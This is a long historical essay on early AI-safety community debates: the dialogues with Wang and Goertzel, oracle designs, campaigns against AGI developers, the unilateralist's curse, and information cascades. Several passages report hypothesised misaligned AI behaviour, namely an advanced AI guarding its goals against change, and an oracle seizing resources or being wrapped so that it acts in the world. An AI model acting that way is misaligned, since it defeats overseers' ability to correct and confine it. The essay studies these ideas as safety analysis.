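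Muehlhauser and Salamon had recommended that humanity speed up research on AI safety and slow down research on AI capabilities. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), Wang disagreed. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. A system that adapts this way keeps forming new goals from its experience, and these need not follow from the goals its designers gave it. He concluded that designers cannot make such a system safe in advance and have to educate it, as parents educate a child. Nobody, he argued, can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. Teachers would learn most of what they needed by working with "baby AGIs", so developers had to build those first. Wang added that people would never agree on which goals to install, and that a machine with excellent goals could still do damage through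 ignorance.

Muehlhauser replied that an advanced AI would protect its final goals from change, because it would be less likely to achieve them if they changed. He also argued that some safety problems, such as working out what people actually want, could be studied without an AGI. When Wang said that only more research on all related topics could improve safety, Muehlhauser asked whether scientists should also try to make bird flu deadlier. One reader said that this felt like an attack. Another thought a closer comparison was ordering the first virologist, in 1892, to stop until he could show that studying viruses was safe. Wang held that nobody yet had the evidence or arguments to justify asking others to slow down, though people were welcome to promote their own approach. On 20 April, less than two weeks after the exchange began, he suggested leaving the matter to the readers.

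Wang's argument against designing safety in advance is also a reason for caution, because if nobody can tell how an AGI will behave until someone has raised it, raising a powerful one is dangerous. One commenter pointed out that children routinely grow up to be awful people, and that a machine would lack the physical limits and fear of authority that restrain most of them. Another replied that the average child grows up to be an average person, and a third asked how dangerous an average person with superhuman power would be. Wang's plan makes most sense if the first AGIs are weak and improve slowly, the same assumption that Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about in 2003. Wang partly anticipated how companies now shape the behaviour of language models, which is mainly by training them on examples and feedback. This is closer to the education he proposed than to writing down a goal, and companies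 cannot guarantee the result.

Goertzel complained that the institute had never made its case. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he said its representatives kept telling him that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness would almost certainly kill everyone, a claim he called the "Scary Idea". When he asked why, they told him that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost never be friendly to humans. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give OpenCog goals that looked benign and a roughly human-like design, bring it up with care and make it part of society. They then fell back on saying that the risk was greater than zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry. He remembered having much the same argument with six of the institute's people over the years, including Yudkowsky,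 Vassar and Salamon. Meanwhile, some of the institute's supporters commented on his blog that it had proved OpenCog would kill all humans.

These supporters made the institute less persuasive. Goertzel could dismiss the strong claim because nobody had proved it, and the weak claim because it was nearly obvious. He asked the institute to withdraw the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously or admit that it was an intuition. Goertzel was one of the few people openly building AGI, and he said he would stop and do something else if someone gave him a rational argument that his work would most probably destroy humanity. The institute was by then more than eleven years old, and Muehlhauser conceded that people there commonly held the view but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after working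 through the arguments.

Goertzel might not have quit, however. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses a paper by Bostrom that came closer to what Goertzel had asked for. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, and that intermediate aims such as staying intact and acquiring resources help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Goertzel answered that intelligence and goals might be separable in principle but would be closely connected in practice. He thought a superintelligence set to calculate the digits of pi would probably drift towards some less idiotic goal. A reader pointed out that plenty of intelligent humans have devoted themselves to pi. Goertzel also said that an aim useful for a "wide range" of goals might not be useful for the goals of the AGIs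 people actually build. This is logically correct, but a developer who can't tell whether his own design falls within that range has a reason to find out before he finishes it.

Goertzel admitted that his confidence in OpenCog also rested on intuition, and that he could argue rationally only that it might turn out benevolent if people raised it properly. He then said that in a modern democracy, a rough intuition is often enough to start even a large project, but getting someone else's work banned requires either an ironclad argument or a good deal of hysteria. Most research works this way, but drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, because other people bear the harm if they are wrong. An unsafe AGI would harm far more people, but no law required Goertzel to prove his system safe, so the burden of proof fell on Muehlhauser.

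The conversations seem to have influenced readers more than researchers. One reader had expected AI safety to go like the Year 2000 computer bug, with anyone competent enough to do critical work also wise enough to prevent an obvious disaster, but the interviews changed his mind. Another concluded that Goertzel did not think carefully about AI. Some found Muehlhauser's jargon and links to LessWrong posts condescending. A harsher critic argued that if someone later found valid evidence of danger, people would ignore it because it resembled what the institute had been saying without evidence. Karnofsky had suggested that the institute could earn credibility and money by producing something useful, such as better speech recognition or translation. Tallinn replied that this was like requiring a cure for a fatal disease to have some other use. But translation software would have shown developers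 that the institute understood their work, though it might also have helped them build AGI sooner.

From 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who often criticised the institute, emailed a wider group of AI researchers a standard set of questions about when human-level AI would arrive, how likely it was to cause human extinction and whether safety had to be solved first. Many of those who replied were much less worried than the institute. Shane Legg of DeepMind, by contrast, ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and didn't think anyone had a good estimate. Yet he doubted that abstract safety work would get far before people understood how an AGI would operate, and he feared that wider alarm might lead companies and governments into a secret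 race. He accepted most of the institute's warning and still went on building AGI. Kruel published only the answers of people who chose to reply, so his interviews can't show what the whole field thought.

### Advice and safer designs

One proposal was to give safety advice to developers who would not stop. In January 2010, Stuart Armstrong wrote in the LessWrong post *Advice for AI makers* that a friend was about to start programming an AI and wanted to know how to make it safer. Armstrong thought his friend was unlikely to achieve much, but he asked readers for recommendations that he could turn into a short "warning pack" for other people in the same position. He considered "don't do it" vital advice but didn't expect anyone to take it, so he asked how to make the programming "less genocidally risky".

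A warning pack takes little effort to produce, and its writers don't have to agree about takeoff, politics or whether Friendly AI is possible. It requires only a measure that reduces the danger without solving the whole problem, and a developer willing to accept the burden of adopting it. Armstrong later proposed one such measure, the oracle, but Nesov objected that guidelines for it would give developers false reassurance.

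That objection is stronger the more people the guidelines reassure. Suppose one project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and good guidelines would cut this to 10%. If the guidelines make AGI look safe enough for a second project to start, the chance that at least one of the two causes a catastrophe is 19%, so the advice has still helped very slightly. With a third project the chance is 27%, and the advice has done harm. Armstrong was counting on developers to admit there was a problem, but Wang admitted it readily and it made little difference.

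People had been proposing oracles for years before Armstrong took them up. Yudkowsky complained in *Dreams of Friendliness* that someone suggested one every now and then. He warned that a superintelligence would look for ways to reach its goals that its designers hadn't thought of, even if its only goal was to answer a question. Tallinn raised a similar worry with Karnofsky. An oracle might need more computing power to answer a very hard question, and he asked what would stop it from taking over the rest of the planet to get it.

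Karnofsky answered, as he later did in his critique, that such a program would only report. Tallinn, like Wei Dai, doubted that it would stay that way. He argued that anyone could write a short "master" program that kept asking the oracle which data to send over the internet to achieve some aim, and then sent it. Together the two programs would act on the world, even though the oracle itself was unchanged. Competing groups would also want to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a person to read the answer. Karnofsky agreed that rivals would feel this pressure but thought it mattered little, because the first reckless owner of an oracle could ask it for superweapons and win without letting it act alone. He had already called the machine "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. On his account, an oracle reduces the risk of an accident but leaves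 open Hibbard's earlier question of who owns it.

An oracle that harmed nobody would still leave other developers free to build an unsafe AI. For this reason, a commenter on *how much friendliness is enough* wrote that the goal was an AI people could trust to build the future by itself, not one that merely refrained from killing them. The people advising developers could disagree with one another, and probably should, since advice that suits OpenCog may be useless for another design. But nearly every serious project has to adopt some adequate precaution, because a single careless developer can defeat the advisers' efforts.

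### Befriending AGI builders

In 2010, Hughes mocked the pessimists for applauding AGI builders at conferences. The people who invited the builders hoped to influence them. Developers who like and respect people worried about safety may tell them what they are working on, and may listen when it matters. Tallinn valued the Singularity Summit as a place where ideas about safety spread. But an invitation also gives builders an audience and some of their hosts' credibility, so it reduces the danger only if it influences the builders more than it helps them.

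The institute went much further than an invitation with Goertzel, making him director of research in 2007. He had already run Webmind, a start-up that employed up to 130 people and apparently believed its AGI was almost complete when it ran out of money in the dot-com crash. After the appointment, he continued developing OpenCog and helped a friend build an AI at a Chinese university. One LessWrong member said the choice had always puzzled him and asked how the institute could persuade anyone to give up building an AGI when its own research director was building one.

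Goertzel's friendship with the institute's leaders was real, but it did not change his plans. He told Muehlhauser that he liked and respected them, that the Summits were excellent, and that the institute did useful work by raising difficult issues in public, whether or not its views were correct. He had worked inside the institute for about three years and still thought its central claim had no argument behind it. Private access to its staff had therefore persuaded him no more than their public writing had.

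The Summit also helped a far more capable developer. Legg and Demis Hassabis, who were then founding DeepMind, spoke there in 2010 and used the event to meet Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Tallinn also invested. The community had helped a new AGI company find funding, as critics of association had feared. But two of the institute's largest donors now owned part of the company, and as investors they could ask it for things that a conference host could not.

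Members of a community can befriend a developer without agreeing with one another, and they can befriend several developers at once. But as the man who answered Hughes had warned, this becomes harder when other members attack those developers in public. A community that relies on friendship therefore has some reason to restrain its own critics, even though its members never agreed to a common message.

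### Refusal, rivalry and publicity

In 2012 the AGI company Vicarious raised $15 million from investors including Good Ventures, a foundation that worked closely with GiveWell, and Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm. In *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a frightened LessWrong member asked what could be done. He imagined that the deal set off $450 million of similar investments over ten years and that a third of the money paid for basic research on AGI. He estimated that this would fund about 1,500 person-years of work at $100,000 each. Someone answered that roughly 10,000 researchers already worked in fields related to AI, so they put in more than 1,500 person-years every two months. Another replied that very little of their work aimed at general intelligence, which was the dangerous part.

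Vicarious never built an AGI, and Alphabet bought it in 2022 for about $100 million. The member correctly expected a flood of investment, but it was many times larger than he had imagined and went mostly to other companies. He also quoted a forum post predicting that whoever got AGI right would own the first company worth two trillion dollars, which was the kind of enthusiasm he wanted to reverse. It might have been easier to start with Thiel, whom the institute already knew, and ask him to attach safety conditions to his investment.

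One commenter proposed a series of plans and asked for criticism. The first, reposted separately as *Convince programmers to refuse to work on risky AGI projects*, was aimed at employees. The commenter argued that AGI companies needed scarce skills and that programmers who turned down unsafe projects could easily find other jobs. But many programmers saw only a small part of a project and had to rely on managers' reassurances. The commenter therefore proposed a confidential hotline for difficult cases and guidelines, written by experts, to help programmers recognise an unsafe project from the inside. Programmers ready to strike could say so anonymously on a website, which would also collect stories from people who had already acted. A union could then demand that the company disclose its safety information and admit outside inspectors.

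The cleverest part was the website, which would show employees how many colleagues had anonymously promised to resign with them. An employee who resigns alone loses her job, and the company hires someone else. If she can see that 40 of her 50 colleagues will leave with her, she knows their departure will seriously hurt the company. In 2009, a reader of Yudkowsky's fundraising post had suggested assurance contracts for donors, which work on the same principle. But anonymous promises are easy to make, and some people would probably not keep them.

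Gwern Branwen, who posted on LessWrong as Gwern, objected that programmers were very hard to organise. He thought the plan might work if it required a small number of key people, but not if it required more than about 100,000. The commenter replied that the United States had between 1.2 and 1.45 million programmers and LessWrong had received over ten million visits, so most American programmers might already have heard of the danger. But the commenter was counting visits as if they were visitors, and 20,000 people visiting daily for 500 days would produce ten million visits. The commenter also proposed surveying programmers to find out how many took the risk seriously and testing ways to persuade the others, which would have been more useful than the estimate.

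To make Gwern's point about key people more precise, suppose that a project needs 50 specialists and 90% of qualified people refuse to join. If 10,000 people are qualified, 1,000 remain and the project can hire easily. If only 200 are qualified, 20 remain and the project stalls. Refusal therefore works best while the necessary skills are rare, which is also when the danger seems most distant and a strike is hardest to organise. Even a successful refusal may only move the work elsewhere. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire, but other contractors continued the programme. Employees returned to open letters in the 2020s, when they knew far more about what their companies were building.

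The commenter's second plan was to threaten investors with competition. If 100,000 open-source programmers promised to build a free and safer AGI whenever a company started a risky one, investors might decide that the company's project wouldn't be profitable. The threat could work without anyone carrying it out, but only if investors believed that volunteers could build an AGI and would drop their other projects to do so. If the threat failed, the volunteers would have to race the company to build an AGI and then release theirs to everyone.

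Another commenter compared this to publishing a small program that turned any laptop into a nuclear bomb. The proposer answered that spies and pirates would steal the code anyway, and that if everybody had an AGI, governments, citizens and criminals would keep one another in check. OpenAI's founders made a similar argument in 2015 for making AI widely available. These checks work only if defence is about as strong as attack. If one AGI can do more damage than many others can prevent, as the objector thought likely, each additional owner increases the danger.

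The third plan was to make unsafe AGI embarrassing. In every major city, hundreds of volunteers in business suits covered with smiling stickers would ask strangers whether they had seen a robot that had been trying to make its owner happy. They would then hand over a pamphlet saying that the companies building such robots didn't know what the robots would do next. The commenter expected public fear to bring regulation and drive investors away. The stickers conveyed Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard's design better than most essays. But investors might have noticed the machine's power rather than its danger, and a machine that powerful would be worth a great deal.

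The commenter also considered patenting every conceivable AGI design and refusing to license any of them until someone had shown it was safe, but listed reasons this might backfire. Patents expire, and they only give their owner a right to sue. They also make the design public, so the plan would hold back companies that obey the law while giving the designs to governments and criminals that don't. Others mentioned hiring the best researchers away from risky projects, though even good universities find it difficult to recruit them. Some participants raised sabotage. Most of those who replied rejected it because it was criminal, would drive research into secrecy and would discredit everyone who warned about AI.

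One commenter objected to all plans aimed at a particular company, arguing that a researcher who knew his AGI was unfriendly wouldn't build it, and that outsiders couldn't tell which of a thousand ambitious projects would work. The community would therefore get little warning and needed measures that applied to every project at once. The commenter recommended spreading awareness of the risk and completing the theory of Friendliness before anyone switched on the first AGI. The institute was already doing both, the commenter noted, so the reply gave the frightened member nothing new to do about Vicarious.

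### Two attempts to classify the options

By then the proposals were scattered across blogs, mailing lists and conference papers. Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected them in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, which MIRI released as a report in 2013 and a physics journal published the following year. They sorted the proposals into three groups. The first covers actions by society, such as regulating or abandoning research, or enhancing human abilities so that people can keep pace with machines. The second covers outside constraints on an AGI, such as confining it to an isolated computer. The third covers safeguards in the AGI's own design, including oracles, machines that learn human values, and Goertzel's "AI Nanny", a moderately superhuman AI that would watch over humanity while people worked out what to do next.

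Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation but saw serious practical obstacles to it. AGI would have great economic and military value, and inspectors would struggle to detect violations. They mostly agreed with people who wanted more funding for research on safe AGI. Their survey made it much easier to compare safeguards, but most of the safeguards it covered depend on developers to install them, and even perfect confinement would fail if a developer connected the AGI to the internet to please customers.

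In *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, distinguished extrinsic measures, which use constraints or incentives to make developers choose safe designs even if they don't want to, from intrinsic measures, which lead them to want safe designs. Hibbard's draft regulation was extrinsic, as were the patents and the threat of a free competitor. Muehlhauser's dialogues, Armstrong's advice and the invitations to the Summit were intrinsic. The refusal plan was both, since it would first change what programmers wanted and then use them to constrain their employers.

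Baum thought earlier work had focused on extrinsic measures, but that intrinsic ones mattered at least as much, partly because they can determine whether the extrinsic ones succeed. Researchers who resent a rule will look for loopholes, which in a technical field they usually understand better than the inspectors do. If they agree with the rule's purpose, they will help write it and report colleagues who break it. He therefore wanted campaigners to study the social psychology of AI researchers, which the institute had learned about mostly from researchers' irritation with it.

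His distinction also roughly separates the proposals that needed people to act together from those that benefited from a variety of approaches. A strike fails if enough specialists stay at work, and a regulation needs a majority that can agree on a demand. Persuasion needs no agreement, and different researchers respond to different people. Moshe Looks at Google listened to Yudkowsky although he found it annoying, whereas Goertzel wanted an argument in the style of academic philosophy and praised a paper by David Chalmers as a model.

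Pressure and persuasion can interfere with each other, however, because they target the same people. Goertzel already resented the Scary Idea, and a campaign to frighten his investors would have promoted it much more loudly. Pressure can also help persuasion, since a developer who expects a strike or a law has a reason to talk to the people who might soften it. In 2012 Goertzel expected neither, and he could end the conversation at any time.

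## 2012–2022: formal arguments for deferring to the group and for judging independently

One person could carry out many of the plans that members proposed in 2012, even if everyone else in the community thought them a mistake. For example, one person could start a campaign to frighten AGI investors or publish safety guidelines that falsely reassured careless developers. Stuart Armstrong worked on the mathematics of such situations that year, and *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) named the problem. Other researchers were studying the opposite danger, that people who follow one another's judgement will all make the same mistake.

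### Why the most optimistic person decides

The full account, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take a step that will affect everyone. The step has a true value, positive or negative, that none of them knows, so each person estimates it and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. The estimates contain random errors and are as likely to be too high as too low. The step happens if even one person takes it.

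A harmful step might have a true value of −1, with each person's error in estimating that value following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person takes the step only if he overestimates its value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If five people judge independently, the chance that none of them takes it is 0.84^5, or 42%, so the chance that at least one does is 58%. With 20 people, that chance rises to 97%. In general, it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is one person's chance of error and N is the number of people.

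Nobody in this example is selfish, reckless or even biased. The average of the five estimates would usually be close to the truth, but the outcome depends on the highest one, and the highest of many estimates tends to be much too high. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) began with the same problem in auctions, where every other bidder thought the item was worth less than the winner did, which suggests the winner may have paid too much.

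In 1859 many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. It took only one who thought it a good idea, Thomas Austin, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a decision closer to the community's. In 1939 he realised that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. Bostrom and colleagues thought it might be too early to say whether he had been wrong to speak.

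The reverse problem arises when any member of a group can block a step. If the step is worth +1 and each of five people has a veto, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will underestimate it badly enough to block it. Treaties that every signatory must ratify have this problem, and so does a community that says nothing in public until all its members agree. Yudkowsky's 1999 rule let his mailing list hold a collective opinion if 80% of members supported it. Under that rule, five people would reject a statement worth +1 only 18% of the time.

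### Talking, holding back and voting

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should act alone (or block others alone) less often, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggested several ways to follow it.

The most obvious solution is to talk first. If the five people share everything they know and act on the average of their estimates, they take the harmful step only about 1% of the time. But they may not know who the others are, and many people still disagree after a full discussion, as Muehlhauser and Goertzel did. Talking can also be the harmful step if the decision is whether to reveal a secret.

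Someone about to act alone who cannot talk to the others should still ask why nobody else has acted, since the most likely reason may be that he has made the largest error. If the true values of possible steps are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two people should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four people only on an estimate above 1. For four people, this cuts the chance of taking the harmful step from 50% to 9%. But they also miss a step worth +1 about 6% of the time, which almost never happens if everyone acts freely.

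The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* complained that people talk about the curse as if it affected everyone, when it affects only those who fail to make this adjustment. That is correct, but the adjustment is hard to make because it depends on how many other people could act, and in the early 2010s nobody knew how many developers there were. If 20 people use the threshold meant for four, somebody takes the harmful step 37% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also doubted that people could do the calculation in practice, because they can seldom put a number on the value of a real decision.

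Their simplest remedy was to let people believe what they like but leave the decision to the group, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps. If everyone lets the tallest person decide, the group takes the harmful step 16% of the time, the same as one person acting alone. A majority vote among five approves the harmful step only 3% of the time and rejects a step worth +1 just as rarely. Groups can also defer to an institution or create one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the following February, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines.

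However, a shared authority may be biased, and it may not cover everyone. If each country obeys its own laws, the country most optimistic about a step decides for the world. Bostrom and colleagues first considered a vote among the people able to take the step, but noted that some who thought it harmful would never have acquired the ability. This would seriously distort a vote among AGI developers, because people who think AGI is too dangerous to build do not usually found companies to build it, so most of them would be left out. A developer might also want a vote but intend to carry on whatever the result. If no vote is possible, people can try to guess how others would have voted, but they tend to overestimate how many share their views.

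Voting also works only if people make different mistakes. If all five take their estimate from the same essay, a majority approves the harmful step whenever the essay is wrong, which is again 16% of the time. Free individual action then also goes wrong 16% of the time, because five people who share one estimate are no more likely to be too optimistic than one person is. Shared opinions therefore weaken the curse but also remove the benefit of voting. The benefit also disappears if just two of the five always copy a third, because those three form a majority and the person they copy decides every vote. Complying in action while defying in thought therefore helps a group only if its members actually form their own opinions.

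### The case for mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues raised a strong objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who did things that most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of the people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. If he had deferred to an imagined vote among those people, he would not have leaked them.

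They answered that history may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others, and that an imagined vote could include the public as well as officials with security clearance. They also suggested that past societies might have been so hostile to independent action that the curse partly offset that hostility. In a hypothetical example, all five members of a group undervalue every new idea by 1, on top of their random errors. A majority vote then rejects half of the ideas worth +1. If any member can act alone, 97% of those ideas go ahead, and the group still avoids 89% of the ideas worth −1.

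*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another reply on LessWrong, treated this concession about history as a reason to reject the principle. But the example supports individual action only where the group is too timid. Bostrom and colleagues thought modern science might no longer be too timid, because it rewards people for being original and first. In the AGI risk community, the bias probably depended on the action being considered. A programmer could win attention and investment by publishing an impressive design, whereas a professor who warned about human extinction might lose the respect of colleagues. The programmer therefore has a stronger reason to hold back than the professor.

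### Publishing a dangerous idea

Often the step that one person could take was to publish something. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be detailed, like the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. It can also be a general idea, like using nuclear fission to make a bomb, because a capable developer may be able to work out the rest. Even drawing attention to well-known facts can be hazardous, because it can help someone who wants to do harm choose the best of many possible methods.

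All of these applied to AGI, since publishing the details of a working method for self-improvement would be dangerous, and even a public warning could attract new developers. Bostrom thought investigating existential risk probably reduced the danger on balance, but he admitted it might not.

Bostrom was also wary of secrecy. He wrote that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, as Margaret Thatcher's government found when its attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former British intelligence officer, made it a bestseller. Yudkowsky's deletion of Roko's post had backfired a year before Bostrom wrote this. Bostrom also quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status from them and so exaggerate the need to keep them. When the danger comes from knowing only part of the truth, the best remedy may be to publish the rest.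 Bostrom didn't choose between restricting some research and leaving all of it free, but he observed that the best argument for complete freedom might itself be about a hazard, namely that convenient exceptions could destroy fragile norms of honesty.

In *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, Aguirre wondered what to do if forecasts on Metaculus showed that superintelligence was probably less than ten years away. Aguirre, a physicist who had co-founded the forecasting site, worried that the news might provoke governments and companies into a race. Critch, a mathematician on leave from MIRI, advised anyone with a potentially dangerous idea not to blog about it straight away, but to ask three trusted people who reason well about extinction to spend a few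 days considering the consequences and whom to tell next. If they see no problem, the idea can slowly be shared with more people, as a software company tries a new feature on a few users before releasing it to everyone.

Critch wanted people to do this even when an idea was very unlikely to be dangerous. If 100 people each release an idea with an independent 1% chance of causing human extinction, the chance of extinction is 63%. He also warned against assuming that nobody else would have the same idea. Around 2010, friends had assured him that no one in government would see the importance of superintelligence within a decade, but he later saw President Obama discuss it in an interview.

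The procedure avoids the mistake of suppressing an idea after people have already read it, but everyone in the circle can also publish the idea. The discoverer and three friends make four people, and if each of them decides alone, the chance that someone releases an idea worth −1 rises from 16% to 50%. If they agree beforehand to publish only when at least three of them approve, it falls to about 1%. Critch's procedure therefore depends on an agreement that he did not mention. It also works less well if the three friends have read the same books and reached the same conclusions. In conversations that the LessWrong member Raemon wrote up in *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, Critch advised people to show their plans to two to four others who think in different ways, which partly fixes this.

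A public campaign is harder to test on a small group because it works by reaching many people, and nobody can make them forget it. Any member of the community could start one against the wishes of the rest. But if members wait for every colleague to approve, each colleague has a veto, and a worthwhile campaign may never begin. This problem became more important as some members considered calling for a slowdown in AI research.

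### How agreement can mislead

The case for deferring assumes that other people's opinions contain information, but they may contain very little if those people were also deferring. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this happens and called it an informational cascade.

In a simple model, people choose between two answers, one after another. Each has some private evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time, and can see what earlier people chose but not why. The first two follow their own evidence. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. If they agree, the third person should copy them even when his own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth person knows that the third would have copied them regardless, so he learns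 nothing from the third and copies the first two as well. Everyone after him does the same, so a newcomer who finds a thousand people in agreement may be seeing the evidence of only two. The group settles on the wrong answer 15.5% of the time, however many people join it, whereas if 101 people each voted on their own evidence, the majority would almost never be wrong.

Raemon worried that something like this had happened to him. Between 2016 and 2018 he went from expecting AGI in 25 to 100 years to thinking that ten years was plausible and thirty quite likely. He admitted that an embarrassing part of this change came from what clever people he respected seemed to think, and that there was a decent chance they were in "a runaway information cascade". He also tended to give Critch the benefit of the doubt, because Critch often said things that sounded ridiculous but made sense after an hour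 or two of argument. A commenter asked what had changed since early 2016 and suggested that most recent progress was incremental. Raemon replied that he should probably weaken his claim. AI has since advanced so quickly that his shorter estimates look better than his old ones, but this doesn't show whether he was in a cascade, since most cascades settle on the right answer.

One way to limit the damage is to say how much of an opinion is borrowed, as Raemon did. Metaculus limited what its users could see. Aguirre explained on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that the site could produce better forecasts by giving more weight to users with better track records and correcting for typical overconfidence. When users said they were 95% sure, they were right about 80% of the time. But the site showed only the median forecast until a question closed, so that users would not simply copy the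 improved one.

### When scientists learn more by sharing less

In a cascade, people see only one another's choices. Kevin Zollman, an American philosopher of science, found that a group can go wrong even when its members share all their evidence. Zollman (2007) ran computer simulations of scientists who choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Each scientist uses the method that looks better at the time, then sees his own results and those of the colleagues he is in contact with. In some conditions, groups whose members knew less about one another's results were more likely to settle on the better method, though they took longer.

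A much simpler example shows why. Five researchers each try a new method once. It works 60% of the time, against 50% for the old one, but they don't know this. If they share their results and drop the method when most of the trials fail, there is a 32% chance that they all abandon it, leaving nobody to discover the mistake. If each sees only their own result and gives up after a failure, that chance is only 1%. Usually somebody carries on and can later show the others that the method works. But on average two of the five go back to the worse method because nobody told them about the successes.

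This is an argument for protecting unpopular lines of research, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. In the example, the benefit of isolation disappears if each researcher runs 100 trials, because 500 shared results would almost never mislead anyone. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, varied the settings of such models and found that many of the changes removed the benefit. It appeared mainly when a small group had little data and the two methods were nearly equal. They called cutting contact "a robustly poor recommendation" in their preprint, though the abstract of the published version omits the phrase.

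*Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) reports a similar pattern from 10,000 simulations of each of several networks, including one based on records of real social contacts. Groups settled on the wrong answer only when everyone was connected to everyone else and the problem was hard, and even then rarely. Randomly connected groups did worse because they often split into separate clusters, and when a cluster settled on a mistake, its members had no contact with anyone who could correct it.

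The community's strategic questions were hard and the evidence was thin, so they seem to be among the cases where less contact might help. But the simulated scientists get a result every time they try something, whereas Muehlhauser had thought it would take at least five years to tell whether one strategy was better than another. Without results to report, isolated groups would be unable to correct one another. The models support Armstrong's decision to keep working on oracles while others worked on Friendly AI more clearly than they support ending public discussion. This is because he kept a different approach alive and still argued with his critics.

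Research on conformity is more directly relevant to deference. Zollman (2010), in *Social structure and the effects of conformity*, found that in some settings a group becomes more reliable when its members conform. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes models in which conformity generally makes people less likely to act successfully. It attributes the difference to the fact that the people in Zollman's model did not gather or share evidence over time, so they could pass on what they knew only by adopting one another's opinions. Conformity therefore helps most when people can't discuss their reasons, such as when the information is too dangerous to share, but in those cases nobody can check whether the trusted person is right.

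### How far to defer to Yudkowsky

In 2022 the community applied these questions to its best-known member, Yudkowsky. That April he published a post about dying with dignity that treated humanity's destruction by AI as almost certain. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought this view was wrong and was spreading because Yudkowsky held it. He thought the post had a large effect despite containing no important new arguments, and he couldn't imagine it having that effect if someone else had written it.

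Garfinkel granted that there were good reasons to trust Yudkowsky's estimates, since Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and had invented many of the main arguments. But a few years earlier Garfinkel had read the old papers and mailing lists, and found that Yudkowsky had worked from a dramatic and confident belief about technology at each stage of his career. As a young man, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to kill everyone, probably within about a decade. Garfinkel thought that in the 2000s Yudkowsky had been more confident of a hard takeoff than the arguments then justified, because he had not dealt with several reasons to expect a slower one. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established safety researchers. He thought this was important because people were choosing careers and making grants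 based on such estimates, and a 5% risk of extinction calls for different choices from a 99% risk.

Garfinkel had labelled his examples as cherry-picked, and critics questioned what they could prove. He later accepted that he had not properly weighed them against the reasons to trust Yudkowsky, and that he should have either defended his conclusion or presented the post as evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He did not accept that any thinker's past would look as bad. Some readers compared the nanotechnology forecast to a foolish school essay. Garfinkel replied that few students base an organisation and years of their lives on an essay, and that the forecast closely resembled the one Yudkowsky was now making.

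One critic argued that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing, because deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously, and Yudkowsky had done more than almost anyone to find those ideas. The critic added that people who explore a new subject will make some bad predictions, and that most of their rivals have cleaner records only because they never predicted anything important. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original. But he thought the community had already decided to take AI risk seriously and now needed a good estimate of how large the risk was. He argued that the first person to notice a danger is not necessarily the best judge of its size, and may even have noticed it first because they are easily convinced.

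Another reason for the critic to trust Yudkowsky was that the community had moved strongly towards his views over the previous decade. The strength of this evidence depends on why people changed their minds. Those who did so because they trusted him add nothing to his own evidence, just as the later members of a cascade add nothing to the first two, but someone who resisted and then changed their mind after examining the arguments adds more. Garfinkel gave the example of Karnofsky, who had gone from dismissing much of the case to making AI risk a priority, and had publicly analysed why he had been wrong. Even Karnofsky's judgement was not fully independent, because he had spent years talking to people who shared Yudkowsky's concerns.

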